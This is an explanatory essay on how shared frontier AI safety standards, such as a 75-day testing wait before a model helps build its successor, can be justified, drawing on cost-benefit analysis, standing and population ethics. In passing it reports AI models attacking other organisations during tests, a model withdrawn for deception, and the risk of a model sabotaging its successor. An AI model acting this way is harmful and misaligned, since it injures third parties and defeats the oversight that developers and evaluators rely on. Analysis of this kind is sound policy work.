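# Justifying shared AI safety standards whose benefits fall on the public and on future generations

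## What a shared AI safety standard is and who must justify it

A shared AI safety standard is a precaution that several AI developers follow, whether by agreement, through a standards body or because a law requires it. It might be a test that every new model has to pass, a limit on what a company may do with a newly trained model, or a duty to let outside inspectors in. Most current proposals cover only frontier developers, the companies that build the most capable AI models, such as OpenAI and Anthropic. These proposals are meant to guard against cyberattacks and biological weapons made with a model's help, and against the loss of human control over AI systems.

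Precautions cost the developer and its investors money, and customers wait longer for a better product. Yet if a precaution lowers the chance of a disaster, most of the benefit goes to people who will never buy anything from the company, many of them not yet born. Anyone who proposes a standard therefore has to explain why developers, investors and customers should accept these burdens when most of the benefit goes to others.

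### Three forms

An agreement between developers is the quickest kind of shared standard to set up. At the end of September 2026, President Trump and six AI companies signed the voluntary White House Accord on Super Intelligence, as Mascellino reported in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (2026). Under the Accord, each company monitors its models during training and use, an internal team and then an outside auditor check the monitoring, and a committee of the board receives the reports. The Accord does not specify a common auditor or a single testing method, according to Business Standard's *US AI accord*. The companies have not yet agreed on what counts as passing, and they are to meet regularly to work out standards.

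Standards bodies fill in that detail. They bring together companies and outside experts to write a technical document that anyone may adopt, and an auditor can then check a company against it. Adoption is voluntary unless a contract or a law refers to the document. In 2023, the International Organization for Standardization and the International Electrotechnical Commission published ISO/IEC 42001, a standard on how an organisation should manage its AI systems. Felstead (2025), in *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks*, lists open standards for safety evaluations among the ways rival developers could work together, and argues that they would raise the industry's lowest level of care and make companies comparable.

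A legal requirement binds even developers that would never have agreed to it voluntarily. Article 55 of the European Union's AI Act requires providers of the riskiest general-purpose models to evaluate them, reduce the risks and report on them. American states have moved first on disclosure, with bills such as California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE. Lawmakers also have to decide whom a law covers. Anthropic's proposal for federal rules, as described in The Decoder's *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a Cold War playbook*, would cover only companies that train a model with more than 10^25 arithmetic operations and either earn over $500 million a year from AI or spend over $1 billion a year on AI research.

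One precaution can take several of these forms, and a scheme that Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett published in 2023 under the name of coordinated pausing shows how. It has five steps, as Felstead sets them out:

1. Evaluators test frontier models for dangerous capabilities.
2. When a model fails, its developer stops training it, stops developing and deploying similar models, and holds back related research.
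3. Other developers learn of the failure and pause their own work on similar models.
4. During the pause, researchers analyse the dangerous capability and put safeguards in place.
5. Work resumes only once the models meet set safety thresholds.

Alaga and Schuett describe four ways to coordinate a pause. Developers might pause under public pressure alone, without committing to anyone. They might sign a contract with one another. Each might sign a contract with the same outside auditor, who would tell all of them to pause when any one of them failed a test. Or a law might require the pause. The steps are nearly the same in each version, but developers' reasons to comply differ greatly, and so do the officials who will want the scheme justified.

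### The pacing proposals of 2026

Coordinated pausing is triggered by a failed test, whereas the proposals that dominated discussion in the autumn of 2026 would slow developers down even without one. On September 12 Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, called for the industry to pace its progress, giving safety work time to keep up without halting development. *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) gives two reasons. The first is that AI had begun to speed up the building of its own successors, a process known as recursive self-improvement. The second is that in July a swarm of OpenAI's agents, programs that act on their own over many steps, had attacked the systems of another company, Hugging Face, during a test. His plan would first place outside evaluators inside each company with access like an employee's, then set common safety standards and limits on the rate of progress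 among companies in democratic countries, and finally seek coordination with authoritarian governments. He expected legislation to be slow, and The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development* quotes him urging companies to set standards together in the meantime.

By November, Amodei (2026) was calling for legislation. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* outlines five principles for it: risk assessments, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, a speed limit on recursive self-improvement, and pacing the frontier. The most concrete is the speed limit, which would bar a frontier model with significantly greater capabilities from helping to improve future frontier models until a waiting period had passed. The period would be perhaps 60 to 90 days at first, and a qualified agency could lengthen it substantially. Lifland (2026) reproduces the passage in full in *Reacting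 to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*. Safety work would have narrow exceptions, according to UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026).

On the same day, OpenAI published a plan of its own, *People must remain in control of the future*. It proposed limits on how far AI may exceed human abilities. At each threshold, developers would have to show that their safeguards are sufficient before going further. UA.News sees a large gap in the plan because OpenAI did not explain what part government would play or what would happen to a company that broke the rules.

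The midpoint of Amodei's range serves as the example here. Under **the 75-day wait**, every frontier developer tests a much stronger new model for 75 days before using it to help build the next one. Research continues in the meantime with the developer's older models, which limits how much the wait can achieve. Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, ran a 60-day wait through a forecasting model built by the AI Futures Project, a research group, and found that it delayed superintelligence by about four months. The group's own projection, reported by Lifland, is that a wait of 60 to 90 days would delay the full automation of AI research by about two months. These estimates come from one model and have wide uncertainty, but they suggest a total delay of a few months. The group's figure already assumes that the wait applies to every incremental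 improvement in the models. Amodei wants the wait in law. Developers could instead agree on it among themselves, or a standards body could write it into a standard, and the case for it would then have to satisfy different people.

### Why nobody collects the benefits

Economists call something a public good when one person's use of it leaves no less for others and people who don't pay can't be excluded from it. A lower risk of catastrophe meets both conditions. A developer that makes its models safer protects its rivals' customers as much as its own, but it can't charge the rivals or their customers for that protection. Everyone else can therefore free-ride, benefiting from safety work while leaving the cost to those willing to pay it.

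Suppose there are *n* frontier developers and a precaution costs each one *c*. Each developer that adopts it lowers the risk by an amount worth *B* to the world, and every developer captures a small share *s* of that benefit, for example through its reputation or the lawsuits it avoids. A developer that adopts the precaution while its rivals do not also loses business worth *L*, so acting alone is profitable only if *sB* > *c* + *L*. If all adopt it together, *L* disappears and each developer also benefits from the others' caution, so the condition becomes *nsB* > *c*.

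In an invented example, six developers can each adopt a precaution that costs $0.5 billion and brings the world $10 billion in benefits. Each developer receives 1 per cent of the total benefit, and a developer that acts alone also loses $1 billion in business. Acting alone therefore gains a developer $0.1 billion and costs it $1.5 billion. If all six act, each gains $0.6 billion for its $0.5 billion, so an agreement is worth signing. But a developer that quietly drops out still collects $0.5 billion from the other five's precautions and pays nothing, so each has a reason to break the agreement. This is why Amodei treats embedded evaluators as the step that makes any pacing commitment verifiable. If each developer's share were only 0.5 per cent, it would get $0.3 billion for its $0.5 billion, and no voluntary agreement would form, even though the world would still gain $60 billion at a cost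 of $3 billion. Only a legal requirement would then get the precaution adopted.

The developers' conduct fits this picture fairly well. OpenAI paused training and testing of its most capable models in September 2026, then argued for common standards partly because the pause had hurt it competitively, according to News' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* (2026). Anthropic has adopted a 14-day waiting period on its own, but its chief executive wants 60 to 90 days for everybody, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put 'speed limit' on AI* (2026).

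Still, Anthropic did announce a 14-day wait, and a developer evidently captures some of the benefit. Amodei says that recruits often chose Anthropic for some responsible practice, and that competitors took an interest in the practice once those recruits told them so. Parekh (2026), in *AI: Dario's 'Pacing 2.0'*, notes that Anthropic's shares were up about 8 per cent in early trading on the day it announced the wait and a six-week delay to its next model, so investors did not obviously object. This is weak evidence, because it covers one morning's trading in a newly listed stock and both measures were short.

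Politics faces a difficulty similar to the market's. In *The Logic of Collective Action* (1965), the economist Mancur Olson argued that large groups rarely organise to get something all their members want, because each member will enjoy the result whether or not they helped, and no single contribution makes a noticeable difference. Small groups do better, since one member's stake may be large enough to justify the effort. A handful of developers facing a bill of billions of dollars will hire lobbyists, but eight billion people who each stand to gain a few dollars' worth of safety will not. The public's benefit is diffuse, meaning that it is spread over so many people that none of them has much reason to pay or campaign for it.

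The political scientist James Q. Wilson classified policies by this contrast. He expected a measure with concentrated costs and diffuse benefits to pass only if a skilled advocate took up the cause of the unorganised, often helped by a scandal. He called this entrepreneurial politics. The autumn of 2026 is a fair example. After a run of incidents in which models broke their developers' safeguards, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced a bill to ban superintelligent AI, as Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* recounts. In the same article, Charlie Bullock of the policy institute LawAI complains that the only federal bill Anthropic's lobbyists had promoted was an industry draft that would override some state AI laws and narrow the government's power to block dangerous models. UA.News reports that one of the company's leading lobbyists promised to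 revise the draft after it leaked.

Developers themselves proposed the standards that would bind them. This seems at odds with the theory, but the algebra allows for it because firms can gain from a rule that holds their rivals to the same caution. Critics instead suspect regulatory capture, in which market leaders write rules that hurt their competitors more than themselves. Limiting the rules to companies at or near the frontier weakens this objection but doesn't remove it, because a challenger would face the full burden just as it caught up. Anyone judging a developer's justification should consider both explanations.

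Future people are even less able to defend their interests than any unorganised public today. They cannot vote, buy, sue or join a campaign, and a scandal cannot prompt them to act. Only people alive now can speak for them, and those people have interests of their own.

### Who asks for a justification

The form of the standard determines which officials have to be persuaded. If developers agree on the 75-day wait among themselves, a competition authority may ask about it, because an agreement between rivals to slow down can look like an agreement to restrict output, as the law firm Holland & Knight warns. The authority will look at whether customers of AI products lose choice or quality and what they get in return, which makes benefits that go mostly to other people hard to use as a justification.

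A legislature deciding whether to make the wait law has no set method to follow. Its members want to know who pays, whether voters will accept it, and why a voluntary scheme would not be enough. They also hear from people who think the measure is too weak. Casar wants a ban, and Andrew Yoon of the nonprofit CivAI called the proposed waiting periods "too fast".

Once a statute exists, a regulator usually has to write the detailed rule and an analysis of its impact. In the United States, Executive Order 12866 has directed agencies since 1993 to assess the costs and benefits of significant rules and of the alternatives, including not regulating. The official who writes the analysis has to estimate in numbers what would happen without the wait, how much the wait would change that, and what the change is worth.

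A court reviews the standard last, generally because somebody has sued. Judges ask whether the agency had the power to impose the 75-day requirement and gave adequate reasons for it, not whether 75 days is the best policy. If the claim is that a government or company has done too little, they ask whether the person suing has suffered the kind of injury that gives standing.

### Adding up gains, or asking what each person is owed

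Regulators mostly rely on cost-benefit analysis, which adds up a measure's gains and losses in money to see whether the gains are larger. For the 75-day wait, an analyst would compare the cost of later products and slower research with the reduction in the chance of a disaster, multiplied by the size of the loss. Gains to some people may outweigh losses to others. A measure usually passes if the winners could compensate the losers and still come out ahead, even if they never do so. The method suits diffuse benefits because a dollar's worth of safety for each of eight billion people counts as $8 billion, however little any of them would do to get it. But the total alone doesn't show who bears the loss or whether they deserved to.

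Rights-based arguments are about what others owe each person. If someone has a right not to be exposed to a danger, a larger total benefit to other people does not by itself justify exposing that person to it. Courts, human rights treaties and many ordinary citizens use the language of rights. Such arguments can support a standard whose costs exceed its measured benefits, or count against one with a net benefit if someone has a strong enough complaint about bearing the burden.

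Amodei mentions that his father died of a disease for which a cure arrived a few years later. Imagine a patient in that position whose cure comes 75 days too late because of the wait. Cost-benefit analysis weighs that death against the deaths the wait is expected to prevent. A rights-based argument depends on whether the patient had a claim on anyone to produce the cure sooner, and on how that claim compares with the claim of a person whom a developer puts at risk without asking. If a billion more people turn out to share the risk, the cost-benefit total shifts heavily in favour of the wait, but on many rights-based views no individual's claim becomes stronger.

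## Deciding who counts as a beneficiary

Before analysts can add up gains and losses, someone has to decide whose to count. Economists say that the people who count have *standing*, a term from law, where it means the right to bring a case. For most regulations the choice hardly matters. A rule on lift cables, for example, affects mainly people who ride in the country's lifts. But the choice may change the result for the 75-day wait, because most of the people it might protect are not the ones who pay for it.

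The candidates form a series of widening groups:

- the customers of AI developers
- other residents of the country that adopts the standard
- foreigners
- future people who will exist whatever anyone does about AI
- future people who will exist only if humanity avoids a catastrophe

Each step outward brings in more people who would gain from safety. It also brings in whatever those people would lose from the wait.

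### Standing in cost-benefit analysis

The traditional instruction was to count effects on whomever they fall. In practice, as Zerbe (2018), in *The concept of standing in benefit-cost analysis*, points out, analysts have always needed something more definite. The term itself comes from Whittington and MacRae (1986), in *The issue of standing in cost-benefit analysis*, who complained that economists paid too little attention to whose benefits they were counting. Their hard cases were foreigners, illegal immigrants, fetuses and criminals. (Does a thief's enjoyment of a stolen car offset part of the owner's loss? Most analysts leave it out.)

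Whittington and MacRae distinguished four ways of having standing. A person may take part in the decision, which is how an American voter has standing over the 75-day wait. Analysts may count the person's preferences, which is how a paying customer has standing over the same wait. If the person can't express preferences, as with an infant, analysts may count the person's welfare directly. Or someone may speak for people who never chose that representative. Somebody born in 2090 depends on one of the last two ways.

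Trumbull (1990), in *Who has standing in cost-benefit analysis?*, tried to settle the hard cases by going back to the value assumptions behind cost-benefit analysis, arguing that the method is useful only so far as people generally accept them. According to Dobes, in *Defining Regional "Standing" for Cost–Benefit Analysis in Federated Countries*, this led Trumbull to ignore national borders. Whittington and MacRae replied that without a boundary the list of costs and benefits would never end. In 1991, Richard Zerbe proposed a legal test that would count only people with access to the country's courts. Under this test, if Canadians can't sue an American factory over its toxic emissions, an American analysis leaves out their injuries.

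Zerbe's test would exclude a German killed by a pathogen that somebody designed with an American AI model if American courts would not hear the family's claim. Trumbull's approach would include that person. Dobes takes a compromise from the economist David Pearce and colleagues, which is to count foreigners where a treaty covers the problem or where there is an accepted ethical reason to do so. Governments have treaties on acid rain and climate change but no comparable one on the pace of AI development, so for now counting foreigners would have to be justified on ethical grounds.

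Dobes objects to the legal test because a court's willingness to hear a case doesn't determine who pays for a project or who gains from it. The objection seems right, but no other test has won general acceptance. In *Standing in Cost-Benefit Analysis*, Boardman, Greenberg and colleagues (2022) found that most government agencies still give analysts only permissive or vague guidance. They recommend deciding three things separately: which territory counts, which people within it, and which of their preferences. The University of Queensland's textbook chapter *Standing and Perspective in CBA* advises analysts to make the decision at the start and to explain their reasons where the law is unclear, and anyone justifying an AI standard will usually have to do both.

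### Customers and other residents

Counting only customers as beneficiaries would leave out other people an AI model can hurt. A hospital that has never bought an AI product can still lose its patient records in a cyberattack that criminals ran with one. Counting only customers does have some appeal, because they are the ones who get later or more expensive products as a result of the precaution, and their purchases give some evidence of what speed and safety are worth to them. Competition authorities also begin with a product's consumers, a term that has its own legal definition.

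The case for the wait is probably weakest when only customers count as beneficiaries. They bear the inconvenience of late products, and the analysis includes only their own share of the reduction in risk, leaving out the benefits to the hospital's patients.

Adding other residents includes nearly everyone to whom the government answers. It also makes the group that bears the burden more similar to the group that benefits, and Gayer and Viscusi (2016) argue that an analysis is more likely to identify the best policy when the two match. For example, a town that ignores the people downstream will pollute its river too much. Including residents means counting the protection that the wait gives people who never use AI. It also means counting more of the harm the wait causes, since the patient whose cure arrives 75 days late may not be a developer's customer either.

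A dangerous pathogen or an uncontrolled AI system can cause harm across national borders. About one person in 25 lives in the United States, so an analysis that counted only American residents would leave out roughly 96 per cent of the deaths in a catastrophe that killed everyone.

### Foreigners, and the American dispute over climate damage

American regulators have argued for years about who counts as a beneficiary of climate policy. Their main tool was the social cost of carbon, which the Congressional Research Service's *Social Cost of Greenhouse Gases* defines as a monetary estimate of the economic effects of emitting one more ton of carbon dioxide. The Mercatus Center's *Why Conservatives and Libertarians Should Think Globally About Environmental Policy* cites an estimate that only 7 to 23 per cent of the damage is domestic. If a ton does $100 of damage worldwide, an agency that counts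 only Americans would value preventing it at $7 to $23. A rule that costs $50 a ton would then fail the agency's cost-benefit test, even though it prevents twice that much damage worldwide.

The Office of Management and Budget (OMB), part of the president's executive office, gives federal agencies general instructions for such analyses in a guide called Circular A-4. In 2003 OMB told agencies to focus on benefits and costs to citizens and residents of the United States and to report effects beyond the borders separately. *Revision of Circular A-4 Is Warranted to Reflect the Advances in Scholarship* (Cordes, 2026) notes that the separate reporting rule limited the role of foreign effects but did not prohibit agencies from including them.

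OMB widened the scope in November 2023. *Comparing the Draft and Final Circular A-4* (Febrizio, Hay and Xie, 2025) explains that agencies had to consider all relevant effects, which could include effects on American strategic interests, on citizens living abroad and, in some cases, on noncitizens abroad. An agency that chose a global analysis had to add a domestic one, unless it could not separate domestic from global effects practically and with reasonable accuracy.

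Most of the nine academics who reviewed the draft for OMB disliked this change, according to *What OIRA Peer Reviewers Advised Regarding Notable Proposed Updates to Circular A-4* (Blomquist, 2025). Blomquist, one of the nine, feared that the exception for effects that are hard to separate would let every global effect into the main result. The economist Kip Viscusi argued that American policy should reflect the preferences of American citizens and does not exist to promote the world's welfare. Cary Coglianese, a professor of law and political science, was content with the draft because he read it as largely keeping the 2003 practice of reporting effects on noncitizens separately. He argued that officials and the public learn more when they can see those effects separately.

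Kenneth Gillingham, an environmental economist, defended the global count. He argued that a simple domestic calculation can misstate even the effects on the United States, because it ignores Americans overseas, indirect effects, and the chance that other countries will respond to American restraint with their own. Blomquist, who made the tally, took part in the dispute, and some of the comments he quotes are milder than his summary. William Pizer, for example, would have allowed a global main analysis for certain reasons, and Christina Romer did not comment on scope. Still, the quotations show broad support for keeping domestic and foreign effects separate.

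Cordes, another reviewer, suggested a middle course in which an agency could count what Americans would themselves pay to protect foreigners. Research suggests they would pay something, but less than a dollar for each dollar of benefit abroad, so the full global figure is an upper bound. This method keeps the analysis answerable to American citizens, although it values a foreigner's safety only at what Americans would pay for it. It can accommodate both Viscusi's principle and Gillingham's concern, provided the agency doesn't also add the foreigners' own valuation and count the same protection twice.

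The argument from reciprocity is at least as strong for AI as for climate. Winter, Van Ardsale and Frazier (2023) argue in *LawAI's thoughts on proposed updates to U.S. federal benefit-cost analysis* that solving problems such as pandemics and climate change requires every country to consider global costs and benefits. If each counts only its own residents, each will do too little, much as a developer that captures 1 per cent of the benefit of a precaution will not adopt it alone. A wait in the United States is also worth less to Americans if developers elsewhere carry on. But this argument depends on other governments responding. The reviewer Joseph Aldy wanted agencies that use a broader measure to explain how they would use it to get other countries to act. A regulator who relied on reciprocity to defend the 75-day wait should have to do the same.

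The narrower rule applies today. OMB rescinded the 2023 circular on 12 February 2025 and reinstated the 2003 version, and by mid-2026 it had listed no replacement. President Trump's Executive Order 14154 also makes it policy to report global effects separately from domestic costs and benefits. The administration went further on greenhouse gases. Clark (2025), in *Guidance Implementing Section 6 of Executive Order 14154*, told agencies to limit any consideration of them to domestic effects unless the law requires more, and generally not to put a money value on those effects, because highly uncertain figures would mislead people when set against more concrete costs. The memo covers only greenhouse gases, but an opponent of the wait could easily make the same complaint about estimates of AI risk.

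An American regulator writing the 75-day rule would therefore base the main result on citizens and residents and report foreign effects beside it. The two results could differ greatly, because many of the investors and developers who would bear the cost are American, while most of the people the wait might protect are not. Including foreign effects would also raise the costs, since foreign customers and patients would lose from the delay, but probably by less than it would raise the benefits. How much the benefits rise also depends on whose valuations the analyst uses. *Equitable Assignment of Standing for Intergenerational and International Environmental Policies*, an article in the Arizona Law Review, recommends valuing risks to foreigners by the preferences of people in each country and publishing the estimates country by country.

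### Future people who will exist whatever happens

A child born in 2060 who dies in an AI-assisted attack in 2070 loses as much as a child who dies in one today. This is the main reason to count future people, and analysts have often done so without much discussion. *The Social Discount Rate* notes that analysts have traditionally not distinguished current citizens from future ones. The Arizona article recommends making the practice explicit and letting representatives of future generations appear in environmental lawsuits.

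Nobody can ask future people what they want, which is the usual objection to counting them as beneficiaries. They may be richer than people today, have better medicine, and care about things that would surprise us, so an analyst who speaks for them could attribute almost any preference to them. This matters much more for estimating how much they would value a forest or a national monument than for judging whether they would want to survive. American environmental statutes give little guidance on how much weight their interests should get, according to Legal Planet's *Whose Interests Count and How Much* (2022), and in practice the weight depends mostly on the discount rate, the yearly percentage by which analysts mark down later benefits.

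Which future people will exist whatever happens depends on the disaster. Suppose criminals use an AI model to release a disease that kills a tenth of humanity in 2035. There will still be people in 2100, so they belong to this group, and they will be worse off because of the disease. If the disaster instead kills everyone in 2035, the only future people in the group are children born before then. People alive in 2100 are not in it, because they would exist only if the disaster were avoided.

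Counting this group therefore strengthens the case for the wait mainly where it prevents disasters that leave survivors, such as a lasting loss of control over AI or the collapse of a health system. It adds little to the case for waiting to prevent near-term extinction. The wait would also delay some inventions for later generations by a few months, a small loss for each person.

Crespi (2011), in *The Fatal Flaw of Cost-Benefit Analysis*, observes that any policy slightly changes who meets whom and when they have children, and that these changes spread until later generations consist of entirely different people. Crespi concludes that standard cost-benefit results are close to irrelevant. That is too pessimistic if an analyst only wants to measure how well off the people of 2100 will be, whoever they are. The problem is more serious for anyone who wants to say that a policy harmed a particular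 person, and is known as the non-identity problem.

### People who will exist only if catastrophe is avoided

If everyone dies in 2035, the people who would have lived afterwards never exist, and it is unclear whether they count as victims. They suffer nothing, and nobody is there to miss the life they would have had. But there could be a vast number of them, so if they count, they may outweigh everything else in the analysis. Population ethics, the part of moral philosophy that compares outcomes containing different people, offers several answers.

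On the **total view**, an outcome is better the more well-being it contains, no matter whose. Extinction is then bad chiefly because it prevents all the good lives that would have followed. The philosopher Derek Parfit illustrated this in *Reasons and Persons* (1984) by comparing peace, a war that kills 99 per cent of the world's population, and a war that kills everyone. He thought the difference between the two wars was much greater than the difference between peace and the first war, because the survivors of the first war could rebuild and have descendants for a very long time. He expected most people to think the opposite.

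Parfit also supplied the strongest objection, which he called the Repugnant Conclusion. If only the total matters, then some enormous population with lives barely worth living would be better than ten billion people with excellent lives. Most people strongly resist this conclusion. Michael Huemer has argued at length that we should accept it and distrust our intuition, since nobody can properly imagine such numbers. Supporters of the total view add that rival theories also have implications that are hard to accept, and that Gustaf Arrhenius and others have proved that no theory can satisfy all of a short list of plausible conditions.

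Someone defending the 75-day wait can also give up part of the total view. A *critical-level* theory counts only well-being above some positive threshold, so adding many people with barely tolerable lives no longer improves the world. If future lives are likely to be good, the theory still gives a strong reason to prevent extinction. But it also implies that adding a life just below the threshold makes the world worse, even though the person living it is glad to be alive.

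On the **person-affecting view**, an outcome is worse only if it is worse for someone who exists or will exist anyway. Jan Narveson summed up its appeal in the 1970s by saying that we favour making people happy but are neutral about making happy people. Few couples who decide against a third child believe they have deprived anyone of anything. On this view, extinction is terrible because it kills everyone alive and may ruin the projects they cared about, but the absence of later generations adds nothing to the loss.

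John Broome objects to this neutrality by comparing three worlds that differ only in one person, Ann. She never exists in world A, has a fairly good life in world B, and has a wonderful life in world C. If adding a happy person makes a world neither better nor worse, B and C each seem exactly as good as A, so they must be equally good. But C is plainly better than B, since Ann exists in both and is better off in C.

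Defenders can reply that "neither better nor worse" need not mean "exactly as good". B and A might be hard to rank, as a career in music and a career in medicine can be, and then nothing follows about B and C. This avoids the contradiction, but it makes the view less useful to a regulator. If adding people creates outcomes that no one can rank, then a precaution that harms everyone now alive and adds many happy people later may come out as unrankable instead of worse.

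A strict person-affecting view also gives no reason, for the child's own sake, to avoid creating a child who will live in constant agony, since that child would not exist otherwise. Many philosophers reject this implication and accept what Jeff McMahan named **the asymmetry**: we have a reason not to create a life if it would be miserable, but no reason to create a life just because it would be happy. A common explanation is that the miserable person exists and has a complaint, whereas someone who would have been happy but was never created doesn't exist to have one.

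Under the asymmetry, future misery counts against survival, but future happiness doesn't count in its favour. Any long future will contain some terrible lives, and if there are enough of them, the asymmetry can lead to the alarming conclusion that extinction would be better. Some defenders answer that happy lives can *offset* miserable ones, cancelling their badness without making the future a positive good. That fits common sense fairly well, but they still have to explain why happiness can cancel another person's misery yet doesn't matter when there is no misery to cancel. The person in misery may also not accept that someone else's happiness makes up for it.

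### An example with 100 people

Suppose 100 people exist and a catastrophe would kill them all. Each would otherwise have 40 more good years. If they survive, 1,000 more people will be born. 950 will have happy lives worth 80 good years each, and 50 will have miserable lives, each as bad as 40 good years are good.

Write *E* for what existing people stand to lose, *H* for the happiness of the possible people and *M* for their misery, all in good years:

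- *E* = 100 × 40 = 4,000
- *H* = 950 × 80 = 76,000
- *M* = 50 × 40 = 2,000

A precaution would cut the chance of catastrophe by one percentage point, so its expected benefit is one hundredth of the value of avoiding the catastrophe. It would take 0.3 of a good year from each existing person, or 30 years in all.

| View | Value of avoiding catastrophe | Expected benefit | Worth 30 years? |
|---|---|---|---|
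| Total view | *E* + *H* − *M* = 78,000 | 780 | Yes |
| Person-affecting view | *E* = 4,000 | 40 | Yes |
| Asymmetry | *E* − *M* = 2,000 | 20 | No |
| Asymmetry with offsetting | *E* + the smaller of 0 and *H* − *M* = 4,000 | 40 | Yes |

On the total view, possible people account for about 95 per cent of the benefit, so the interests of the 100 hardly affect the answer. If the precaution meant losing 50 years instead of 30, only the total view would still support it. If 100 of the thousand possible lives were miserable instead of 50, *M* would rise to 4,000 and avoiding the catastrophe would have zero value under the asymmetry without offsetting. With still more misery, the catastrophe would be better than avoiding it under that view.

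A different disaster kills 90 of the 100, but the ten survivors rebuild, and 1,000 later people exist whether or not it happens. The damage deprives each of those later people of 10 good years. The loss is 90 × 40 = 3,600 years for existing people and 10,000 for later ones, or 13,600 in total. Those 10,000 years count on every view in the table, setting aside the complication about identity, because the thousand will exist anyway. On the person-affecting view, this disaster is more than three times as bad as extinction, where the loss was only 4,000 years. On the total view, it is far less bad than extinction. Many people will take the person-affecting ranking as a reason to doubt that view. Parfit's two wars bring out the same disagreement between the views.

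On the total view, the case for the 75-day wait depends almost entirely on whether it lowers the risk of extinction or some other permanent collapse. Even a tiny reduction could outweigh the harm of delay. A person-affecting analysis is closer to an ordinary safety assessment, which weighs the deaths the wait might prevent among people now living against the harm of treatments and products arriving late. Under the asymmetry, the case depends largely on what sort of future the wait makes more likely. A wait that helped prevent a future of widespread suffering under uncontrolled AI would count as beneficial on all these views, while one that merely prolonged humanity's existence might not.

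Trumbull's condition, that the value assumptions need general acceptance, is a good reason to keep possible people out of the main result, because philosophers and the public disagree about them. A regulator can count residents in the main result and report foreigners and each kind of future person on separate lines, so that legislators can decide which groups to count. If the wait already passes when only residents are counted, its supporters may not need the total view. They should still check the other lines, because each group has costs as well as benefits.

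### Common mistakes

The easiest mistake is to count one group's costs and another group's benefits. Dobes found that Australian states compared the local cost of cutting greenhouse gas emissions with a carbon price that probably reflected damage to the whole world. The business case for Canberra's tram counted extra income tax as a benefit to the city's territory, although that tax goes to the national government. An analysis of the wait would repeat the error if it compared American companies' lost profits with eight billion lives and left out the foreign patients who also wait longer for a cure. It would make the reverse error if it compared the delay to customers worldwide with American lives alone.

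Another is to write "future generations" without saying which kind. Winter and colleagues ask agencies to treat future generations as a group when they report who gains and who loses from a rule. That works well for people who will exist anyway, since an analyst can estimate how the people of 2100 would fare with and without the rule. With extinction, nobody is alive in 2100 in one of the two cases, so the analyst needs one of the views above before the entry for future generations means anything. Arguments that begin with sympathy for our grandchildren and end with a figure for trillions of possible lives have switched from people who will exist anyway to people who may never exist, usually without a stated reason.

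The word "humanity" leaves the same choice unstated. It may mean the people now alive, everyone who will ever live, or the species itself, which could survive a disaster that killed almost all its members. A standard can be good for one of these and bad for another, so a reader can't check a claim that the 75-day wait "benefits humanity" until its author specifies the countries and birth years of the people included and whether they would exist without the wait.

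## Showing what the standard changes

After naming the people a standard is meant to benefit, an analyst still has to show that it benefits them. This means comparing what would happen with the 75-day wait to what would happen without it, which economists call the baseline. The effect of the wait is the difference between the two.

### Setting the baseline

The baseline should account for the care developers would take without the standard, since they were already becoming more careful in 2026 without a law that required it. Zvi reports in *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned* that OpenAI cancelled the release of Astra 6.1 after its own tests found more deception than in the previous model. Mathur reports in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* that Anthropic moved more than 100 additional employees to safety work and fixed over 18,000 security issues in its own systems. Anthropic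 also adopted its 14-day wait, so a legal wait of 75 days would add only 61 days there, though it would add all 75 at a developer with no such rule.

Companies can also withdraw voluntary measures. In 2023 Anthropic promised to define its fourth level of safeguards by the time its models reached the third. According to Obsolete's *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments*, Anthropic released a third-level model in May 2025 without defining the fourth level in all the detail it had promised. Anthropic replied that a 2024 revision had replaced the old commitment. An analyst can allow for such changes by estimating the probability that a company will keep a voluntary measure. If there is a 70 per cent chance that Anthropic keeps its 14-day wait, the expected voluntary wait is about 10 days and the law adds about 65 days.

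Even past conduct can be hard to establish. Anthropic says it moved a training run from November to January, but Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* points out that nobody outside the company saw the original date.

Existing law belongs in the baseline too. In June 2026, President Trump's Executive Order 14409 called for a framework under which developers give the government access to new models for up to 30 days before public release. The White House intends to keep the framework secret, according to *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer* (De Mooy, 2026), so outsiders can't tell how much testing it involves. The framework overlaps only partly with the 75-day wait, which applies to a developer's own use of a model in research.

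Future laws are harder to include. In a survey for the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*, the median expert gave a 50 per cent chance that the United States, Britain or the EU would restrict a model's initial release on safety grounds by 2030. An analyst can estimate the effect of the wait twice, once against today's law and once against the law that seems likely.

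### From changed conduct to avoided harm

The wait protects people only if it changes what developers do, that change lowers the chance or size of some harm, and the named beneficiaries would otherwise have suffered that harm.

The best evidence of the change in conduct is a developer's internal records of when a model finished training, when researchers first used it, and which model did which work. An embedded evaluator can check these records.

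The evidence on whether testing prevents harm is mixed. OpenAI's tests of Astra 6.1 found a fault serious enough to stop a release, but several of the worst incidents of 2026 happened during tests. KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model* lists three companies that Google's Gemini broke into during a test of its hacking skills, and another that Meta's Muse attacked after a misconfiguration let it reach the internet. Anthropic reviewed 141,000 evaluation runs and found that Claude had hacked three organisations. A 75-day testing period means more such runs, so it could increase this danger unless the standard also requires secure test environments.

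For the standard to help, it must also cover the developer whose model causes the harm. Stephen Casper, a computer scientist interviewed in Harvard Gazette's *Is it already too late to reduce catastrophic AI risk?* (2026), expects a very large AI-enabled terrorist attack to involve either a poorly safeguarded commercial model or an open-weight model, which anyone can download and run. If criminals steal a hospital's records with a downloaded model from a developer outside the standard, the wait does little to protect the patients. The case for the wait is stronger for loss of control over AI, because a model that sabotages its successor would do so inside a developer's own research, where the wait applies.

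### Current estimates of the total risk

Several groups have estimated how likely AI is to cause a disaster. Between 19 May and 10 June 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute surveyed AI experts, members of the public and superforecasters (people with excellent records at predicting world events). Its main question was about a catastrophe, directly caused by AI, that kills more than a tenth of the world's population within five years. In September the institute asked four leading AI models a similar question and published their answers in *Automating Catastrophic Risk Forecasts* (2026).

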